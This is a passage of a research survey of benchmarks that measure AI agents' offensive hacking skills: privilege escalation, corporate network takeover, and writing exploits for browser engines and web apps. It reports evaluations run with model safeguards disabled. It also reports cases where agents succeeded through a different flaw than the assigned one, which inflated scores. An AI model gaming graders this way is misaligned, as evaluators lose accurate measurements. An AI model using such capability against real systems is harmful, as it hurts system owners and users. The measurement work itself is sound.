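Normann and colleagues had deliberately left container flaws out of the training, and the model failed only on the container machine, in eight of ten runs. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model from Google with no special training, solved that machine in all ten. The small model usually noticed that it had access to containers and gained administrator rights inside one, but it could not get from there to the computer itself. The 93% success rate therefore shows that a cheap model can be reliable on flaws its makers prepared it for, but gives little evidence of how such a model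 would do on an unfamiliar system.

Small models have improved even without special training. Qwen3 4B succeeded in 41% of runs, while Llama 3 8B, twice its size, had solved none of the machines unaided in the earlier study. But Qwen3 4B's success rate depended heavily on the instructions. In a second set of tests, it fell from 42% with detailed instructions to 22% with minimal ones, while the specially trained version stayed between 88% and 92%.

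An attacker who already has an account on a Linux computer with a common flaw therefore no longer needs a leading model or a data centre for the remaining step. The attacker also doesn't have to rely on an outside company that could watch what the model does, which is part of why open-weight models are difficult for policymakers.

### AutoAttacker and its fourteen tasks

The tests on the Linux machines measure only whether the agent can become administrator. *AutoAttacker* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of actions an intruder might take after breaking in. The team, from the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft, set up an isolated network of Windows and Linux machines and defined fourteen tasks, nine on Windows and five on Linux. The simplest was to write a file on the victim's computer. The more complex ones included moving to another machine with stolen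 login data and carrying out a simulated ransomware attack.

AutoAttacker divides the work among four components. A summariser condenses what has happened so far, and a planner proposes the next action. An experience manager looks up similar actions that worked in earlier tasks, and a navigator compares the proposed action with those examples and chooses what to do. AutoAttacker runs the commands through an ordinary shell or a public attack toolkit.

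Xu and colleagues ran each of the fourteen tasks three times at each of three settings for output randomness. GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs at the least random setting and in 39 at each of the other two. The paper describes the first result as a perfect success rate, but its detailed results show one failure. GPT-3.5 succeeded at least once on only three tasks, and two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of the time, completed none. The Llama models had too little knowledge of the attack tools and did not follow the required format.

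GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on the AutoAttacker tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo solved only four Linux machines in its standard set-up, because success was measured differently in the two tests. Each AutoAttacker task required a particular result, and for the complex tasks the instructions often included the method. Happe and colleagues note that even the less detailed instructions could include the technique to use. GPT-4 therefore seldom had to find the weakness itself, but it had to carry out a known step correctly, which still took up to 21 rounds on average for the ransomware task.

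The conditions also favoured the attacker. In tasks set after a break-in, it already had remote control of the victim's machine. Xu and colleagues had turned off the antivirus software, and they acknowledge that security products generally detect and block the toolkit they used. A run stopped when the navigator, which relied on the same language model, judged the task complete, and GPT-3.5 often failed to determine whether it had finished. The secret file that Normann and colleagues used is a more reliable test, because a model cannot pass it by wrongly concluding that it has succeeded.

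On the ransomware task, when given only a general objective, GPT-4 succeeded in all three runs with access to the experience manager's stored actions and in none without it. The stored actions came from seven earlier tasks, several of which were parts of the same attack, so GPT-4 was largely combining steps it had already performed. With detailed instructions, it succeeded in all three runs without the stored actions but took about twice as many rounds.

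These results are from 2024, and the models tested are long out of date. The closest newer measurements on Windows come from a harder test, in which nobody tells the agent which technique to use.

### A company network with the attacker already inside

Active Directory is the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage their users. It groups accounts and computers into domains, and whoever controls a domain can take over every account in it. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito used a public training network with five Windows servers in three domains. The network contains many flaws, and simulated employees use it in the background. The agent worked from a Linux machine on the same network, as if an intruder had already got in. It had a list of likely usernames and general instructions about the tools, but nothing that pointed to a specific flaw.

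The harness was an early version of Cochise, the planner and executor described above. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did the planning and GPT-4o carried out the tasks. In each of six runs of about two hours, the agent took over between one and three accounts, for a total of five different accounts. Happe and Cito counted an account only if the agent had recovered its password or successfully used its stolen login data. On average, the agent ended a run with more than six promising leads that it had not followed up.

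The reported cost of $17.47 per account is the average of the six runs' separate figures. Dividing the total cost by the total number of accounts gives $12.63. The planner made up 94% of the spending.

On average, 36% of the agent's commands were invalid. The tools rejected many of these at once. In other cases, a tool accepted a meaningless value and then reported what looked like a network problem, which could mislead the agent. One password-cracking program failed in 94% of its uses because the agent gave it unusable data. The agent still made some progress in every run because it could read many of the errors and try again.

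The agent succeeded in some ways that an ordinary scanner could not have. It read files on shared folders and recognised an employee's password inside a script. It also noticed that the usernames came from the television series *Game of Thrones* and guessed passwords to match. But when it read a message between two characters that contained a likely password, it identified both people and did not add the password to its guesses.

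Because the training network and its solutions are public, Happe and Cito looked for signs of memorisation, such as an agent using a correct password before finding it, and saw none. This rules out the simplest kind of contamination, but the model could still have learned from published accounts which kinds of attack tend to work on this network.

Happe and Cito repeated the test in 2026 with the current version of Cochise and two newer models, running each five times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took over about 16 accounts per hour and Claude Opus 4.7 about 38, compared with just under one per hour in the 2025 study. Gemini cost $0.11 per account and Claude $0.74. The rates varied widely from run to run, and the harness had also changed, but the increase since 2025 is far too large for either to be the main reason.

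The number of accounts still overstates the improvement. An agent that gains control of a domain's central server can copy everyone's login data in that domain, so one success may add many accounts at once. The number of domains is a better measure. Each model took at least one domain in every run and all three in three of its five runs. They did equally well by that measure, although Claude cost $21.35 per hour and Gemini $1.75.

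Happe and Cito attribute this ability to the models because the harness is so small, and they call the improvement since their first study especially concerning. A little structure may still help, since in pilot runs an even simpler agent designed for ordinary programming broke into the network but did not get through the later stages of an attack. Happe and Cito do not generalise from this result because it came from one combination of agent and model at one point in time.

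### Linux and Windows compared

Researchers have tested the Linux machines much more thoroughly than the Windows network. About twenty models have attacked the twelve Linux machines across the three studies, some of them 120 times. For the Windows network, the replication report for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* lists five combinations of models with six runs each, and the 2026 Cochise test added two models with five runs each.

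Cost and effort explain much of the difference. A fresh Linux machine with one flaw is easy to set up. According to the replication report, the Windows network needs a computer with at least 48 gigabytes of memory and can take two to three hours to install. Its software licences expire after 180 days. Agents also damage the network as they attack it, so researchers should rebuild it after every run. These difficulties are unfortunate because a Windows network is closer to what an intruder finds in a large company.

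Claude Opus 4.7 is the only model with results on both of the newer tests. It succeeded in every Linux run but took over all three domains of the Windows network in only three of five runs. These results don't show that Windows is harder to attack, because the tests required different things. A Linux run required one flaw on one machine, while taking over the whole Windows network required combining discoveries from several servers. But the Windows network had many flaws, so an agent stuck on one could try another, which was impossible on the Linux machines.

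AutoAttacker used both systems in one study and found the opposite difference. Across all three settings, GPT-4 succeeded in 79 of 81 runs on Windows and 40 of 45 on Linux. But the Windows tasks included several very simple ones, and all the failures came from three of the fourteen tasks, so these results aren't evidence that Windows is easier either.

The Linux and Windows experiments differed more clearly in how many commands were valid. Happe and colleagues found that OpenAI's models consistently wrote valid, if sometimes convoluted, Linux commands, whereas more than a third of the commands in the first Windows network study were invalid. The agent typed into a Linux shell in both cases, but attacking a Windows network from outside takes specialised programs with fussy and inconsistent syntax. In AutoAttacker, the models also mistakenly typed commands meant for a different shell from the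 one they were using.

Neither test leaves much room to measure further progress. Happe and Cito compare their Windows network to a badly maintained one at a small or medium-sized company, and suggest that future tests use better-protected networks, several layers of machines, or defenders who respond to the attack. The simulated networks that government institutes use already have more machines and longer attack paths.

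## Tests of writing exploits and payloads

Most of the flaws in the command-line experiments were configuration mistakes, which an intruder can exploit with a few ordinary commands. Other vulnerabilities are bugs in a program's code, and writing an exploit for one can take an expert days. Researchers have also tested models on this task, but the claim that a model "can write exploits" may refer to any of three different abilities.

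### Three tasks and how researchers score them

The easiest task is to write a payload of a known type. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Testers have collected such texts for decades, so a model only has to produce another one in the same style, without knowing anything about a particular website.

Writing an exploit for a known flaw is harder. The model gets a program with a specific bug, usually with the bug's public description and sometimes with the patch, and has to make the program do something it should not. To exploit a zero-day, the model also has to find the bug, without knowing whether there is one.

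Scoring varies as much as the tasks. Some researchers check only that a payload is valid, meaning that a database or browser would accept it as correctly written. Others check whether it gets past a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests resembling attacks. Harmless text also gets past a filter, so this check shows little unless the researchers confirm that the payload does something. A better check is to run the payload against a test target and look for an effect, such as a changed database. For programs like browsers, the strictest check is whether the attacker gains control, meaning that the program runs code the attacker chose.

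A high score for validity is weak evidence that a model can take control of a target, because most of the work comes after writing a valid payload. A well-formed payload may not fit the target at all. One that crashes the program shows that the bug is there, but the attacker still has to turn the crash into a way of reading and changing the program's memory, get around its protections, and make it run new code. In one test on 41 bugs in Chrome, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 but gained full control with none.

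### Payloads for web applications

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, Gabbireddy (2026) tested whether a language model could rewrite cross-site scripting payloads so that they looked different but behaved the same. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to pass malicious code to other visitors' browsers. Gabbireddy compared the behaviour of the original and rewritten payloads in a browser. An untuned model preserved the behaviour 15% of the time, and further training on examples of successful rewriting raised this to 22%. Adding the rewritten payloads to the training data of an attack detector did not improve the detector.

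*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) compared seven generators, which produced 240,000 payloads in total, and tested about 200,000 valid ones against ten web filters. It also checked separately whether a database would execute each payload, which guards against counting harmless text as a working payload.

The baseline was a rule-based generator modelled on sqlmap, a widely used tool for automatic SQL injection. It produced 1,000 payloads in each of five runs. The generator used only sqlmap's collection of payloads and drew from it at random, whereas the real sqlmap first examines the target to work out what might fit. This is a fair baseline for payload writing alone, but a model that beats it would not necessarily beat sqlmap.

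*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents running on GPT-4o that used sqlmap on a billing system and confirmed a flaw. The supervising agent still told the others to write their own payloads, and all 12 failed. When the agents returned to sqlmap, it extracted the whole database.

*Malla* (2024) also tested attack code from criminal services built on language models, requesting exploits for specific published flaws. Of the 22 programs the services produced for two SQL injection flaws, only five contained an SQL injection payload, and eight just printed a description of the flaw. Some services could produce payloads of the right general type, but these were basic and did not fit the flaws in the requests. The models behind those services are now long out of date, but a payload of the right type must still fit a particular flaw to exploit it.

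### Fifteen known flaws and the 87% figure

The best-known early result on known flaws comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers set up isolated copies of open-source software with 15 real flaws, 14 from the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities and one from an academic paper. Most of the flaws were in websites, and the rest were in Python packages and container software. The harness was 91 lines of code and gave the model a browser, a terminal, a file editor and web search.

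GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts when given the public description of each flaw. It succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. The nine other models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight ones, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. The descriptions probably helped with exploitation as well as the search, though, because without them GPT-4 correctly identified five of the flaws but exploited only one of them. The agent also tended to try variations of one type of attack without switching to another.

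There are good reasons not to take 87% as a general success rate. The test had only 15 flaws, so each one accounts for almost seven percentage points. Fang and colleagues could use only open-source flaws that they managed to reproduce. Five of the 15 involved cross-site scripting, and two of those five came from the same catalogue entry. The descriptions of the flaws also helped GPT-4 a lot. Real attackers can read them too, so providing them is fair in a test of known flaws, but the result does not show that GPT-4 could break into a website it knew nothing about.

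GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, which weakens the objection that it succeeded by memorisation. However, the agent could search the web, so it could have found instructions for exploiting the flaws that someone posted later. The researchers also judged success by hand. At OpenAI's request, they left the agent's instructions out of the paper, but they offered to share them if asked.

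The comparisons with other methods are also weak. Two standard vulnerability scanners scored zero, but several of the flaws were of a kind that these scanners cannot examine. Fang and colleagues estimated that each successful exploit cost $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert, assuming the expert needs half an hour. Several of the same researchers later spent between 5 and 24 hours on each flaw when they built CVE-Bench. That included setting up the vulnerable software, but half an hour still seems too short.

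### CVE-Bench from 2025 to 2026

CVE-Bench, by Zhu and colleagues, is a harder and more systematic test. It uses 40 web application flaws from a few weeks in May and June 2024, all rated "critical" in severity. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as changing the database, logging in as the administrator or making the website unresponsive, and a program checks this automatically. The agent gets the public description of the flaw in the one-day setting but not in the zero-day setting.

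The best of three harnesses, all running GPT-4o with five attempts per flaw, succeeded on up to 13% of the flaws. The paper is inconsistent about whether this result was with or without descriptions of the flaws. Zhu and colleagues report 13% with descriptions in the introduction, but 13% without them and 25% with them in the results section. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists published CVE-Bench scores of 10% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, which is consistent with the introduction.

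On either reading, the score is far below 87%, even though GPT-4o was newer than the GPT-4 that Fang and colleagues used. The harnesses differed, but the GPT-4o test also used more severe flaws and more rigid scoring. The 87% therefore probably reflects the choice of flaws at least as much as the model's ability.

The score does not strictly measure whether an agent can exploit the listed flaw, because Zhu and colleagues also count attacks through other flaws as successes. AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness, did better without descriptions of the flaws than with them because, as the logs show, it sometimes found an easier flaw than the listed one. In a payroll system, for example, it got in through the login form. Counting this as a success makes sense from the owner's point of view, since the intruder is inside either way.

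Less than a year later, in February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the original version of CVE-Bench, according to *CyberEvolver*. Auditors later found problems with how that version judged success, and its maintainers have since changed the criteria. At least one published evaluation of that version also covers only 34 of the 40 tasks. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but these problems are unlikely to account for most of the rise in scores. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using CVE-Bench because scores were too close to the maximum.

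Models have not mastered web attacks in general, though. BB Arena runs agents against 100 private web applications without giving them source code or hints, and counts an application as solved only if the agent completes all four stages of the attack. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led, having solved 22. The site's operator sells such applications as training material for AI, so it has an interest in showing that they are still difficult for models.

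### From a crash to control of a browser engine

By the spring of 2026, the public tests were too easy to tell the best models apart. Anthropic said in May that none of the public exploit benchmarks had been hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argued that Mythos Preview was further ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits than nearly saturated tests had shown. Two harder benchmarks appeared that spring.

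*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs inside web pages. V8 has a sandbox, a barrier meant to stop an attacker who corrupts V8's memory from reaching the rest of the process. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the fix, which shows roughly where the flaw was. It has 300 turns to write an exploit, with one action per turn.

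Lee and Brumley score 16 abilities in five tiers. The lowest tier only requires the model's code to reach the part of V8 that the repair changed. The higher tiers require it to trigger the bug, then read or change memory inside the sandbox, then do so outside it, and finally take control of the program. The grading program uses new random values each time, so an exploit cannot pass by repeating an answer from an earlier run or a published account. The models hard-coded a memory address in 429 submissions, and none earned credit for it.

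The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each level in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Gained some memory access inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
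| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 would look about three quarters as good as Mythos Preview if the test measured only the result in the first column. GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's coding tool instead of their standard harness. More turns would probably not have helped the other models much, because failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. In one case, Mythos Preview used a route that Lee and another expert had privately considered and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

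Mythos Preview was expensive, at an average of $204 per run. Its 123 runs cost about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw in the version of V8 then in use, although an exploit that works in a test environment would not automatically qualify.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, but by default it does not see the repair. To succeed, it has to run code on the target and retrieve a secret, and it gets no credit for partial progress. A second AI agent then reads the record to confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw, so an agent that got in through an easier one, as AutoGPT did in CVE-Bench, would fail.

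With a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and GPT-5.4 came third with 54. For these runs, the developers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the researchers had switched off standard defences in the target software. With those defences on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero.

### GPT-6 Astra and the newer browser test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI allows five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if the model runs its own code in any of them. Otherwise, the mark is the share of the 16 abilities that the model has demonstrated. Running code is one of the 16, so a full score means that Astra ran its own code in all 41 tasks.

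The table gives some of the scores from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. OpenAI tested its own models without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

| Model | SEC-bench Pro | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | 20 recent V8 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.1% | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not given | not given | 30.4% | not given |
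| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70% | 22.0% | not given |

*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests whether models can find bugs in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. A model passes if its input triggers the flaw, even if it doesn't take control. OpenAI used an earlier version that had only the browser engines, and Astra scored twice as high on it as on ExploitGym. The flaws differ, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a higher score on a test that doesn't require taking control.

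The full score on ExploitBench is probably inflated, as OpenAI points out. In one task, Astra failed to write an exploit for the assigned flaw, then recalled another published flaw in V8 and used it to take control. The random values in the grading program cannot prevent this, because the exploit was real even though it used the wrong flaw.

OpenAI built a new test to rule out memorised answers, using 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The drop from 100% cannot all be attributed to memorisation, because the tests differ in other ways. The new one uses official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone, and OpenAI says that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all. The scoring must also differ, because 39% of 20 is not a whole number. The new score is probably an average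 over several attempts, which is stricter than taking the best of five.

OpenAI says that Sol's 5.5% is an artefact of the 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. With that figure, Astra's score is a little over three times Sol's, rather than seven times. Twenty flaws in one program are a small sample, but this is still the best evidence here that Astra can write exploits it has not seen before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model discovered two zero-days during the test and used them as part of an exploit.

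### Finding and exploiting unknown flaws

Several tests of Astra aimed at zero-days from the start. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 targets similar to software in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, which are programs that execute other code, but only five of the 14 programs that read particular file formats.

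OpenAI's experts also gave Astra two well-protected targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but offered no ideas. The model had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. It broke out of the browser's sandbox in 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to administrator rights within 12 hours. These two successes contributed to OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model's cybersecurity abilities, but they are not enough to estimate a success rate.

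*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a test by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. The test has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Depending on the challenge, the model has to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
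|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The elite group also has only seven challenges. It would therefore be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the success rate at any one level, or to assume that future models will master the levels in order.

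Irregular describes some of Astra's zero-days in general terms. One let an attacker with network access run code on a widely used database server, including the latest version. Another, in a browser's JavaScript engine, also gave an attacker control, but the browser's content sandbox was turned off for the test, so a real attack would need a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

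Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. Different test conditions may explain the discrepancy. OpenAI's experts gave Astra many assistants and internet access, and let it work for up to 41 hours on one target. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet and spread them over hundreds of challenges. The two organizations may also mean slightly different things by "hardened".

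Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) reports that an unreleased model found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. It describes five complete attacks, which needed little or no action by the victim. Like OpenAI's expert-led tests, these are selected successes, so they show what a model can do but not how often it fails.

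### What the tests leave out

An exploit that passes ExploitBench performs a harmless action to prove that it has control. Lee and Brumley say that a real attacker would still have to make it do something useful, hide it from security software and keep access afterwards. The exploit also only has to work on one known version of V8, while an attacker often does not know exactly which version the victim is running. It must succeed in three rounds with different memory layouts, which tests its reliability to some extent.

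The benchmarks also let a model try hundreds of times and reset the target after each crash. On a live system, repeated crashes might alert the owner, so a score for the best of five attempts is more meaningful when an attacker can practise on a copy first.

Irregular measured evasion separately, and its results suggest that the skills used in an attack do not all improve together. In a set of smaller challenges, Astra's average success rate for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from 85% for Sol, but its rate for evasion was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. In longer scenarios that combine several steps of an attack, Astra averaged 59%, up from Sol's 27%.

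The benchmarks for known flaws also don't show how many computers are still vulnerable by the time an exploit is ready. Most of the flaws are old, and owners who install updates have long been safe from them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this directly with Firefox. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's source code some time before users receive the update, and in the meantime anyone can study a fix to learn what the flaw was.

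Ament and colleagues gave such repairs to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Using about $1,000 of computing, it produced working exploits for six recent Firefox releases before the fixes reached users. If a victim merely loaded a web page, an attacker could have read files on the computer and stolen saved passwords. Wang and colleagues reported in May that GLM 5.1, an earlier model in the same series, had solved four of ExploitGym's 898 tasks.

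## Benchmarks that score an attack stage by stage

An agent that can write a working exploit may still fail a test because it spends the whole run on the wrong service. Its result then looks the same as that of an agent that cannot write exploits. To find out which skill was missing, researchers score each stage of the attack separately. They often also give the agent the correct result of the previous stage, so that they can test later skills even if it made an early mistake.

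### How failures add up

Suppose an agent must pass six stages to complete an attack. If it has the same chance p of passing each stage, regardless of its results at the others, its chance of completing the attack is p⁶. An agent that passes each stage 90% of the time therefore completes only about 53% of its attacks, and one that passes each stage 50% of the time completes 1.6%. Improving from 50% to 90% per stage makes complete attacks 34 times as common.

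Real stages are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Some targets are easier than others at every stage. If an agent passes every stage on half of its targets and fails every stage on the rest, it scores 50% at each stage and 50% overall, not the 1.6% that multiplication gives. Agents can also go back after a failure and try another route, which the multiplication ignores. Other effects lower the real figure. For example, a test that supplies the correct result of the previous stage doesn't measure the harm from a nearly correct one, such as a wrong version number that leads the agent to pick an exploit for a different release.

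### PentestEval

For *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built 12 vulnerable web systems modelled on real break-ins. Two certified testers designed the systems, and three other experts attacked them independently to produce reference answers for 346 tasks.

The benchmark has six stages. The attacker collects information about the target, gathers possible weaknesses, filters out those that do not apply, chooses which to attack next, writes an exploit, and revises it if it fails. Yang and colleagues did not score the first stage, because standard tools do it by a fixed procedure. They tested nine models on the other five in over 3,000 evaluations, each time giving the model the experts' answer to the previous stage.

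| Stage | What the score measures | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 | Claude 3.7, 0.41 |
| Filtering weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 | Claude 3.7, 0.78 |
| Deciding what to attack | Correlation with the experts' ranking | 0.25 | Qwen-Max, 0.34 |
| Generating an exploit | Share that had the intended effect | 0.26 | Qwen-Max, 0.44 |
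| Revising an exploit | Share of syntax errors repaired | about 0.6 | GPT-OSS-120b, 0.81 |

Only some of these scores are success rates. The overlap is the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on either. If the experts list five weaknesses and the model lists eight, including four of the experts' five, the overlap is 4/9, or 0.44, even though the model found 80% of the weaknesses the experts listed. For decisions, Yang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They describe decisions and exploit generation as reaching "only around a 25% success rate". That is right for exploits, but the figure for decisions is a correlation, and it means the models' priorities were only weakly related to the experts'.

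About half of the filtering errors came from misreading a range of version numbers written in symbols, although the models interpreted the same range correctly when it was written in words. When deciding what to attack, the models assessed each weakness separately and missed that one had to be exploited before another. In nearly half of the failed exploits, the model left out required values. For example, GPT-4o supplied only four of the twelve values that one exploit needed.

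Yang and colleagues then ran attacks through to the end, using GPT-4o in every run. They tried each of five methods three times on each of the 12 systems, for 36 runs per method and 180 in all. PentestGPT succeeded in 14 runs (39%) when human experts carried out its suggestions and in 11 (31%) when another agent did. Two fully autonomous systems, PentestAgent and VulnBot, succeeded in 1 run (3%) and 2 runs (6%). Chance could easily explain the gap between the two versions of PentestGPT, but not the gap between PentestGPT and the autonomous systems. All the methods received correct information about the target at the start, so even the 31% does not cover a whole attack.

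The fifth method, a simple pipeline that ran the stages in a fixed order, also succeeded in 31% of runs. Multiplying GPT-4o's five stage scores would give a predicted success rate of about 1%. The pipeline did better because it needed only one usable weakness and a working exploit, and did not have to match the experts' lists or rankings.

Many of the agent's failures began with mistakes in earlier stages. When Yang and colleagues supplied the correct list of weaknesses, success rose from 31% to 50%. Adding correct filtering raised it to 53%, and adding correct decisions raised it to 67%. (The paper's counts of fully and partly solved systems don't match these last three figures. They imply at least 56%, 58% and 72%, but success still rises at each step.) Yang and colleagues say that decisions had the largest effect, but by their own percentages, the correct list of weaknesses added 19 points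 and correct decisions added 14. In the remaining failures, about a third of runs, the agent's exploits did not work even though it knew exactly what to attack.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided an attack into only two stages. They set up 70 web applications with known flaws and asked agents to identify the flaw by its number in the public CVE catalogue. If an agent gave the wrong number, the researchers gave it the right one and let it continue. They tested five open-source agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 of the applications.

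Yu and colleagues conclude that agents are much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but their test gives little reason to think that finding flaws is harder. The agents found about half of the flaws unaided, and the best one exploited 90% once it knew what the flaw was. But that agent also had a library of sample exploits, which the agents in the unaided search did not. Without the library, the five agents found 48–58% of the flaws and exploited 48–66%, and for four of the five the two rates were almost the same. The library made a large difference to both stages. With it, the agents found 84–90% of the flaws and exploited 62–90%, so exploitation was, if anything, harder.

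The better evidence for hidden skill is the 51 cases in which an agent without the library failed to find the flaw but exploited it after learning its number. An ordinary test would have recorded all 51 as failures. If the count covers the five agents on the 50 applications, as its place in the paper suggests, the agents exploited 44% of the flaws they had missed and 68% of those they had found. One would expect this difference if some targets are easier at both stages.

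### Three hundred servers

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the agent received only the target's network address, a few standard tools and the goal of getting a shell on the target. Each of the 300 servers ran one vulnerable service alongside either one or three secure ones, so the agent had to work out which service to attack. It had 40 minutes or 40 steps, and the researchers counted a server as compromised if any of three attempts succeeded.

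The 19 models scored from 10.7% (Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model) to 69.3% (Gemini 3 Pro), with Claude Opus 4.5 a close second. The extra secure services made little difference. Models that did better on LiveBench, a general test not focused on hacking, also broke into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on servers with one secure service and 0.83 on those with three. Luo and colleagues infer that attacking ability grows with general ability. They attribute the strongest models' remaining failures mainly to missing or badly used tools, not poor reasoning.

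The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers, so a model that knows how to exploit one flaw may gain ten successes from it. The tools also included Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits. Gemini 3 Pro used it to exploit a flaw published three months after the model's training data ended. The model still had to recognise the service and choose the right exploit, but it did not have to write one. Luo and colleagues note that getting a shell on one server is only the start of a serious attack, and that real networks may have active defences.

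### Why the figures disagree

Gemini 3 Pro broke into 69% of the servers in Luo and colleagues' test when told only their addresses. In Yu and colleagues' study, the same model exploited at most 66% of flaws without sample exploits, even when told which flaw to attack. The results are compatible because the studies tested different flaws, and because Luo and colleagues provided ready-made exploits and counted the best of three attempts.

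The harness also affects how often attacks succeed. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a harness that used GPT-4o to attack seven services on one practice machine and succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, or 84%. PentestGPT, with human involvement restricted, succeeded in 13 of 70. The 31% and 3% in PentestEval also came from GPT-4o, but the attacks there often had several steps and the targets were more varied.

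| Test | Model | What the agent received | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, automated PentestGPT | GPT-4o | Correct information about the target | Completing the attack, averaged over three runs | 31% |
| *APT-Agent* | GPT-4o | Known services on one practice machine | Completing the attack, averaged over ten runs | 84% |
| Luo and colleagues, best model | Gemini 3 Pro | A network address and ready-made exploits | A shell in at least one of three runs | 69% |
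| Yu and colleagues, best agent | Gemini 3 Pro | The flaw's number and sample exploits | The expected effect on the target | 90% |

Changing only the model can double a score. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, ran one simple harness on 30 web challenges and solved 9 with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Dhakal (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, also found that the same harness performed substantially better with newer models. Dhakal asks researchers to test a plain agent on the same model before they credit a gain to their design. Such a test would have helped readers of the early PentestGPT study. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) cites another benchmark, CAIBench, where results varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the combination of model and harness. Models scored about 70% on CAIBench's security questions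 but only 20–40% on its multi-step tasks.

A percentage from one of these tests is therefore useful mainly for comparing agents within that test. The figures 31%, 69% and 90% are not on a single scale and do not show progress from one paper to the next.

### Contamination and hints

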